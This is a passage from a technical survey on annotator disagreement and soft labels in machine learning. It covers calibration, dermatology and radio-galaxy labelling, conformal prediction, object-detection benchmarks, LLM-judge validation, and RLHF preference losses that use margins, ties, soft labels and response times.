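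Another method needs fewer annotations. It keeps the ordinary calibration error but scores the model on each item against one annotator's answer, drawn at random. A model that outputs the vote shares is then right 60 per cent of the time when it is 60 per cent sure, so its error is zero apart from chance. One answer per item is enough if there are many items. However, errors on different items can still cancel within a bin, whereas the distance for each item would reveal them.

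Matching annotators' votes is the right aim when readers can reasonably interpret a sentence in different ways. But if someone can find out what the animal in a blurred photo is, calibration against the true answer is a better test than agreement with annotators' guesses.

### Skin conditions with several possible diagnoses

In dermatology, the true diagnosis is often unavailable because confirming it may take an invasive test. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, studied a dataset of ordinary camera photographs covering 419 skin conditions. Each dermatologist had given a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that might explain the photograph, with ties allowed.

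The standard method for turning these lists into a reference label gives a condition one point for each first choice, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third. Tied conditions share the points for their rank. The condition with the highest total becomes the reference label.

In one case, haemangioma, a growth of blood vessels, scored 2.83 points across six dermatologists' lists, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, scored 2.33. The reference label was therefore haemangioma, although five of the six had listed melanoma and only four had listed haemangioma. Testing against this label would not have penalised a model for missing the possible cancer.

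Stutz and colleagues replace the single reference label with many plausible ones:

1. Divide each condition's points by the total, to get a probability for each condition.
2. Draw 1,000 alternative sets of probabilities scattered around those values, using a Dirichlet distribution. A setting for how far to trust the dermatologists controls the scatter.
3. For each draw, take the most probable condition as the reference label and score the model.
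4. Average the scores.

The trust setting works like a number of annotators. When it is set to six, melanoma comes out ahead of haemangioma in about four draws in ten. The researchers also tried a second model of the lists, Plackett–Luce, in which a dermatologist picks a first diagnosis at random in proportion to the probabilities, then picks the next from those that remain. They consider it more suitable because it handles ties more sensibly.

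At a medium level of trust, at least a quarter of the test cases had a seriously uncertain reference label. Top-3 accuracy, the share of cases whose reference label is among the model's three best guesses, differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws.

That range is about what independent coin flips would produce. If a coin flip decided whether the model succeeded on a quarter of the dataset's 1,949 test cases, and the other results were fixed, the best and worst scores in 1,000 draws would typically lie 3.7 points apart. Most of the uncertainty about single patients cancels out in the average, so the overall score can be fairly steady even when there is a great deal of doubt about each patient.

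Average accuracy also fell when the researchers trusted the dermatologists less. They conclude that standard tests can overstate performance by several percentage points. They can't give a single corrected figure, because nobody knows how much to trust the dermatologists, and the overstatement is measured against a model of the dermatologists' opinions. Scores fell much further when a classifier had to find the two or three most probable conditions instead of only the top one, and this also changed which of the four classifiers scored highest.

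Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk did not remove the problem. Most cases had some evidence for more than one level of risk, so a figure such as "accuracy on high-risk cases" depends on whose list is used to decide which cases are high-risk. When two dermatologists informally reviewed some of the most disputed cases, they attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive pictures, and little of it to mistakes.

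The choice of test cases can also affect how doubtful the reference labels are. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares AI models with individual dermatologists, which requires three separate opinions on each case. All three dermatologists had found the images usable in 318 cases, but because of how the public labels were structured, the researchers could reconstruct each dermatologist's opinion in only 78 of them. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case and lower confidence than the other 240. Selecting cases for this technical reason therefore left a more doubtful set of reference labels, which would tend to lower the scores of both doctors and models.

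### Prediction sets with a guarantee

A classifier can also express doubt by naming several classes. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing such sets so that they contain the correct class at least a stated share of the time, say 90 per cent. It works with any classifier:

1. Set aside some labelled items that the classifier has not trained on, known as the calibration items.
2. Write down the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class of each one.
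3. Find the threshold τ that about 10 per cent of these probabilities fall below. With 99 items, it is the tenth smallest.
4. For a new item, name every class whose probability is at least τ.

If τ is 0.3 and a new photograph gets 0.6 for dog, 0.35 for cat and 0.05 for fox, the set is {dog, cat}. Writing α for the permitted error rate, here 0.1, the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where C(X) is the set for item X and Y its correct class. The guarantee requires the new items to come from the same source as the calibration items. It holds on average over items and does not promise 90 per cent for any particular photograph.

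The "correct class" in the second step usually comes from a vote. Suppose 60 per cent of a group of blurred photographs show dogs, but the majority label is "dog" for all of them, and a classifier gives each one 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat. Each calibration item then contributes 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 and every prediction set is {dog}. These sets always contain the majority label, but contain the real animal only 60 per cent of the time.

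*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) instead draws labels at random from each calibration item's soft label. In the example, four draws in ten are "cat" and contribute a score of 0.4, so the threshold falls to 0.4 and the set becomes {cat, dog}.

They tried this on the skin photographs with a target of 73 per cent, close to the classifier's top-3 accuracy. When they set the threshold with majority labels, the sets held only 62 per cent of the probability that the dermatologists' lists assigned. With ten random draws per case, coverage reached the target, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. Larger sets are less convenient for a doctor, but the smaller ones left out conditions that the dermatologists considered plausible.

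The proven guarantee is weaker than the measured result. With several draws per item, the calibration items are no longer independent of one another, and Stutz and colleagues can prove coverage of only 1 − 2α when the target is 1 − α, or 46 per cent for a target of 73 per cent. Using one draw per item restores the full guarantee but makes the result depend more on chance. Setting aside a further batch of calibration items nearly restores the guarantee. In every version, the guarantee applies to labels drawn from the experts' combined opinions, so it may not hold for the true labels if those opinions are wrong.

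### Astronomers who chose the same class when unsure

Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*. Radio galaxies eject jets of plasma that telescopes detect as lobes. In the class FRI, the lobes fade with distance from the centre; in FRII, they end in bright spots; and a hybrid has one lobe of each kind. Eight astronomers labelled images from a collection of 1,256, though few labelled them all. Including the collection's original labels, each image had an average of 4.7 labels.

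Several of the astronomers reported that they chose FRII whenever the image was too coarse to show the galaxy's shape. This was reasonable because FRII galaxies tend to be brighter and so make up more of the distant galaxies that a telescope can detect. But when everyone makes the same guess, an unclear galaxy gets a unanimous label. The average entropy of the labels was 0.25 for galaxies voted FRII and 0.40 for those voted FRI.

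When annotators agree unanimously on an ambiguous item, every random draw from their label gives the same class, so calibration doesn't account for the ambiguity. The threshold can then be too high and the sets too small. Walls and colleagues say that their sets may have missed the correct class more often than the method's guarantee allows, but they cannot check, because nobody can get a second view of a distant galaxy.

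The compressed labels made set sizes change abruptly. At a target of 84 per cent, almost every set contained one class, but at 85 per cent a significant share contained two or all three. Walls and colleagues think that many ambiguous galaxies had almost identical scores and so crossed the threshold together. The small number of calibration images, about 157, probably contributed. The correlation between set size and the entropy of the astronomers' labels was only 0.30.

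Two proposed remedies are to collect more labels per image and to ask annotators how confident they are. Asking about confidence looks more promising, since extra astronomers who also tend to choose FRII would only add more votes for it.

### When several ratings are reasonable

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, for example to mark replies as toxic or harmless. They check this automated judge by comparing its ratings with people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the instructions allow more than one reasonable rating but the form accepts only one.

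Suppose people rate 100 replies. Forty are clear. For the other 60, people consider both "toxic" and "harmless" reasonable, and they choose "harmless" when they have to pick. Two automated judges might then compare as follows:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear replies rated correctly | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Rating given to the other 60 | toxic | harmless |
| Agreement with people's single choices | 40% | 90% |
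| Ratings that people consider reasonable | 100% | 90% |

Judge B scores higher in the usual comparison only because it chooses among acceptable ratings as people do, even though Judge A never gives a rating that people would reject. Guerdan and colleagues therefore ask raters for every rating they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. Across eleven rating tasks, they found that judges selected for agreement with forced choices performed up to about 30 per cent worse than judges selected using the fuller answers.

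The fuller answers do not settle every choice between judges. If a developer uses the judge's ratings to decide which replies to block, Judge A blocks 60 that people would have let through. A developer who cares about that needs to say how the judge should treat borderline replies, and then test the judge against that rule.

### Objects missing from the reference labels

Missing labels may also be a bigger problem than doubt about classes. An object detector draws a box around each thing in a picture and names its class. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel four widely used test collections. Some annotators marked every object they could find, others drew the boxes, and at least eleven people then classified the object in each box, giving it a soft label.

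The new labels contain 40 per cent more objects than the old ones on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 60 per cent more on KITTI, a collection of street scenes. On COCO, the researchers counted 16,219 missing objects but only 254 with the wrong class. Some detectors' scores changed a great deal. The figures are average precision, in per cent, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms:

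| Detector | COCO, old labels | COCO, new labels | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

This comparison used only objects whose soft label gave one class at least 80 per cent, so Penquitt and colleagues attribute the changes to missing objects rather than ambiguous ones. They also describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable. That is fair for COCO, where only close neighbours swap places, but Grounding DINO moves from fourth place to first on KITTI. KITTI is unusual because its makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled. The other three detectors in the table had trained on its labels and had presumably learned to ignore objects in those regions.

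The soft labels can also be used to test whether detectors are unsure about the same objects as people are. Average precision was almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with the distance between predictions and soft labels. On COCO, Faster R-CNN had the lowest average precision in the table, but its probabilities for correctly located objects were the closest to people's, with an average distance of 0.25, compared with 0.38 for Grounding DINO. Part of that lead may come from the scoring, because Faster R-CNN was the only detector that gave a probability for "no object here", and the researchers had to construct one for the others.

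Even with eleven opinions per object, the answers depend on how the question is asked. The form suggested a class for each box, and people tend to accept a suggestion when they are unsure. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class's share of the answers was 16.8 percentage points higher than among people who saw no suggestion. A statistical correction reduced the difference to 7.2 points.

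## Hesitation between two answers when training language models

People who help to train language models usually choose the better of two replies to the same request, rather than assigning a class. In one example from MultiPref, a collection of such comparisons, replies of 356 and 53 words address whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. A form with only two options would record the same answer from an annotator who is 60 per cent sure that the short reply is better and from one who strongly prefers it.

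### From a choice to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a request and a reply and returns a single number, the reward. They then train the language model to write replies that get high rewards. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model is often a language model with a small extra layer that converts its last internal state into that number.

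The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects rewards with choices. If d is the gap between the rewards of replies A and B, then

P(annotator prefers A) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Solving for the gap gives d = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of preferring A. The gap is 0 for an even preference, 0.405 for a 60 per cent preference and 2.20 for a 90 per cent preference.

When the annotator chooses A, the training loss is −ln σ(d), the cross-entropy against a hard label. The loss is 0.69 when the gap d is 0, 0.51 when it is 0.405 and 0.02 when it is 4, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Opposite choices on the same pair would limit the gap, but training data often contain only one label per pair. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses HelpSteer3 data, in which 97 per cent of the requests have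 a single pair of replies. Only choices about similar replies can then limit the gap.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. A reply's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of writing it to the original model's. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), if a share p of people prefer reply A to reply B, training should multiply the original ratio of A's likelihood to B's by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With β at 0.1, an even split leaves the ratio unchanged and a 60 per cent preference multiplies it by 58, while a hard label, which treats p as 1, sets no limit on how far the ratio can grow.

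### Margins, ties and soft labels

A graded form lets annotators report how strong their preference is. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), they chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, which the researchers coded as a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. Meta's Llama 2 had introduced a loss for such answers in 2023:

−ln σ(d − m)

The number m is a margin. A "much better" reply needs a larger gap than a "slightly better" one to reach the same loss, but both losses keep falling as the gap grows. With m = 1, even a "slightly better" label pushes the gap up harder than a plain hard label does. If 60 annotators call A slightly better and 40 call B slightly better, the gap settles at 0.73, which corresponds to a 68 per cent preference for A instead of 60 per cent.

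Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying the loss by m instead of subtracting m from the reward gap. As with any weighted hard label, this changes how fast the gap grows but doesn't limit it. Both methods treat the grades as evenly spaced, though they may not be. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids grades by asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, and uses the weaker preference's reward gap as the margin for the stronger one.

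Another option is a "tie" button. A model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 assumes that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α), P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Chen and colleagues set α to ln 3, so that equally good replies tie half the time. When the gap is 0.405 in A's favour, A wins 33 per cent of comparisons, B wins 18 per cent and 48 per cent are ties. The loss for a win equals Llama 2's loss with a margin of α, and the loss for a tie is lowest when the gap is zero. However, a tie, like a label of (0.5, 0.5), doesn't show whether the annotator found the replies equally good or could not judge them.

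A soft preference label records the probability p itself. The loss is then

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

and its minimum is exactly at the gap that matches p. DPO with this loss is called conservative DPO. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) links graded answers to such probabilities and proves that the extra grades have a statistical benefit. It also notes that the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest, which removed the weakest preferences from that training.

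*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses p differently, in the loss −ln σ((2p − 1)d). The multiplier 2p − 1 is 0.2 for a 60 per cent preference and zero for an even one. The table shows how strongly each kind of record pushes the gap at three points in training:

| Record | At a gap of 0 | At 0.405 | At 4 | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | up 0.50 | up 0.40 | up 0.02 | no limit |
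| Hard label with a margin of 1 | up 0.73 | up 0.64 | up 0.05 | no limit |
| Soft label of 0.6 | up 0.10 | none | down 0.38 | 0.405 |
| Geometric average with p = 0.6 | up 0.10 | up 0.10 | up 0.06 | no limit |
| Tie with α = ln 3 | none | down 0.15 | down 0.94 | 0 |

### Predicting preferences and writing better replies

In the geometric-averaging experiments, conservative DPO often did worse than hard labels, even though it is the only one of these methods that settles at the right gap for a 60 per cent preference. The researchers trained a small language model, PaLM 2-XS, to plan everyday tasks, using preference probabilities from a larger model, PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L then compared the trained model's plans with GPT-4's. The trained model won 66 per cent of comparisons after training on hard labels, 36 per cent with conservative DPO and 72 per cent with geometric averaging. On a set of helpful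 conversations, the win rates were much closer, at 16.2, 16.1 and 19.8 per cent respectively.

Yet conservative DPO was on average the best of the three at predicting which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. The researchers explain the mismatch with a simple simulation in which most of the training examples have low rewards. A model that reproduces modest preferences faithfully stays close to those examples, so its most likely output is still poor. Losses that exaggerate the preferences move the model further towards the better outputs. This is a serious objection to soft labels when the aim is to write the best reply rather than to estimate how many people would like it. But PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, so they contained no human doubt, and it also judged the results.

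Chen and colleagues also used ties that did not come from people. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and paired the two with the closest automatic quality scores. Adding these near-ties to ordinary DPO, with one translation marked as the winner, made the model's translations worse. When the loss treated them as ties, quality did not drop and the model stayed closer to the original.

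Ordinary DPO trained only on clear wins also gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for near-ties it had not seen. In one test, its reward gaps on these pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version, which had trained on ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also found benefits from modelling ties and suggested collecting ties from human annotators next.

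### Weak preferences and firm disagreement

A 60 to 40 split over the necklace replies can mean that everyone finds them about equally good, or that 60 people firmly want a short answer and 40 firmly want the details. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.405 in both cases, but either reply will do in the first case, while each will annoy many people in the second.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied individual annotators' answers in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair of replies, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators preferred opposite replies on 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Some annotators firmly preferred one reply while others firmly preferred the other on 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2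 pairs.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted every likely cause. They listed length as a cause in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the replies in 14 and 24 per cent respectively. They conclude that most of the disagreement reflects personal taste or an unclear request, but they inferred this from the texts and did not ask the annotators.

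They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on either the majority choice or every annotator's answer. In both versions, the reward gap between the two replies was about as large for disputed pairs as for pairs on which annotators agreed. Training on every answer made the MultiPref model less decisive even where annotators agreed, lowering the average probability it gave its preferred reply from 0.79 to 0.67. Using small gaps to pick out firmly disputed pairs worked slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.46 when the model was trained on the majority choice and 0.44 when it was trained on every answer.

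One likely reason is that the model gives each reply a single number. If most people like detail, a detailed reply gets a high reward, whether or not a minority strongly dislikes it. Zhang and colleagues instead train a model to predict a mean and a variance for each reply's reward. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve, which they divide into a tie (within 0.5 of zero), a slight preference (0.5 to 1.5) and a firm one (above 1.5). Two curves can give the same 60 to 40 split and still predict very different answers:

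| Reward difference | Firmly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Firmly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.25, standard deviation 1 | 11% | 30% | 37% | 19% | 4% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 4 | 45% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 27% |

This model predicted choices as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models. Its AUC for finding firmly disputed pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is better than chance but too low to identify individual pairs reliably.

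*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes instead that every comparison has one true answer. Like Dawid and Skene, it estimates an error matrix for each annotator, here with the classes "A", "tie" and "B", and uses the results to adjust the strength of the training signal. This suits data from careless annotators, but it would treat the 40 people who want a detailed answer about necklaces as mistaken.

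Weak preferences may also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some recorded choices come from stable preferences, some from weak ones that depend on context, and some from no preference. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated some of their comparisons after three days and favoured the same reply in 68 per cent of 75 cases. The "slightly better" ratings were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

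### What response time can reveal

The drift-diffusion model, introduced earlier for labels, also describes choices between two replies. Here v is the strength of the annotator's preference for A, and a is how far the balance must tip before she chooses. The model's formula for the chance of a right answer now gives the probability of choosing A, and it is the Bradley–Terry formula with a gap of 2av. With a set to 1, the average decision times are:

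| Share of choices for A | Reward gap | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.73 |
| 98.2% | 4 | 0.48 |
| 99.97% | 8 | 0.25 |

Choices alone barely distinguish the last two rows, since a hundred answers would contain about two for B in one case and probably none in the other. Decision time, however, falls by half between them. Response time can therefore show how strong a clear preference is but, like labels, it hardly separates a weak preference from none.

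*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this relationship to find a person's favourite option in a limited time. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals v/a, the strength of the preference relative to the person's caution. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, using response times consistently reduced the number of wrong recommendations. As the theory predicts, response times helped when preferences were strong but added little when they were weak. The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model, which the method assumes, so the simulations favoured the method.

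*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and to comparisons the learning program did not choose. For linear reward models, it proves that the error of a standard choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the true weights, while the variance of the paper's own estimate grows only linearly. Its tests used artificial and partly artificial data and included an image task.

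Long texts are a practical problem for these methods, which usually assume that everything except the decision takes a constant amount of time. At 240 words a minute, the two necklace replies take about 102 seconds to read, whereas two 50-word replies take 25. That variation can easily hide a difference of a second or two in decision time. Annotators may also skim or start deciding before they finish reading.

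Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to reduce the problem by comparing times only within the same annotator's answers and grouping texts by length. Their method ranks preferences from fastest to slowest and trains the reward gaps to follow the same order. In simulations it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using only 61 to 83 per cent of the data, but on MultiPref response time was not a useful signal. They suspect this was partly because annotators also had to enter the strength of their preference, rate separate qualities and give reasons on the same form.

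### Does recording strength improve the model?

Kaufmann and colleagues used the same ranking method with two other signals from MultiPref, and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate set of replies. Using how strongly annotators said they preferred a reply, "slight" or "clear", raised the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, and let the model match the ordinary model's score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Stated strength may have helped less partly because most answers had the same strength, which left few pairs to rank.

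How a model uses stated strength also matters. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the HelpSteer2 preferences and tested them on the original RewardBench. The score was 91.5 without strength, 91.5 with strength as a margin and 92.7 with strength as a weight. They report only one score for each method, so chance may explain part of the difference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) still adopted the weighted loss for its own reward models.

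The HelpSteer2 experiment could not show the value of recording near-even preferences, because most such pairs were excluded before training. The form had no "tie" option, and Wang and colleagues also removed the 10 per cent of pairs with the most scattered answers and the 22 per cent whose average preference strength rounded to zero. These steps raised agreement, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.49 to 0.88, but removing disputed pairs was bound to produce much of that increase.

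Similar cleaning may explain a result from Khorasani and colleagues, who compared one annotator of a HelpSteer3 pair with the others when the others all favoured the same reply. That annotator agreed with them 96 per cent of the time when their preferences were weak, and every time when they were moderate or strong. If HelpSteer3 followed the HelpSteer2 rule, the three answers kept for each pair differed by at most two points. Two annotators who said "better" could then never appear with a third who preferred the other reply, so the rule would guarantee the perfect agreement.

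Khorasani and colleagues also trained language models with strength margins and compared their replies with those of models trained with ordinary DPO, using a reward model as the judge. On 800 requests, the one-billion-parameter model won 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no clear improvement. The eight-billion-parameter model won 54.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 51.4 to 58.2). SimPO, which ignores stated strength, won 58.9 per cent at the larger size.

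The paper's own best method had a win rate of 65.3 per cent. It combines strength margins with a correction for reply length and a learned scale for each request, which makes the loss less sensitive on some requests than on others. Without the learned scale, the win rate was 56.6 per cent. A small network estimates the scale from the gaps between five trial models' rewards and the annotators' stated strengths, not from anyone's reported doubt, so the scale may reflect unclear requests, difficult tasks or the trial models' own errors.
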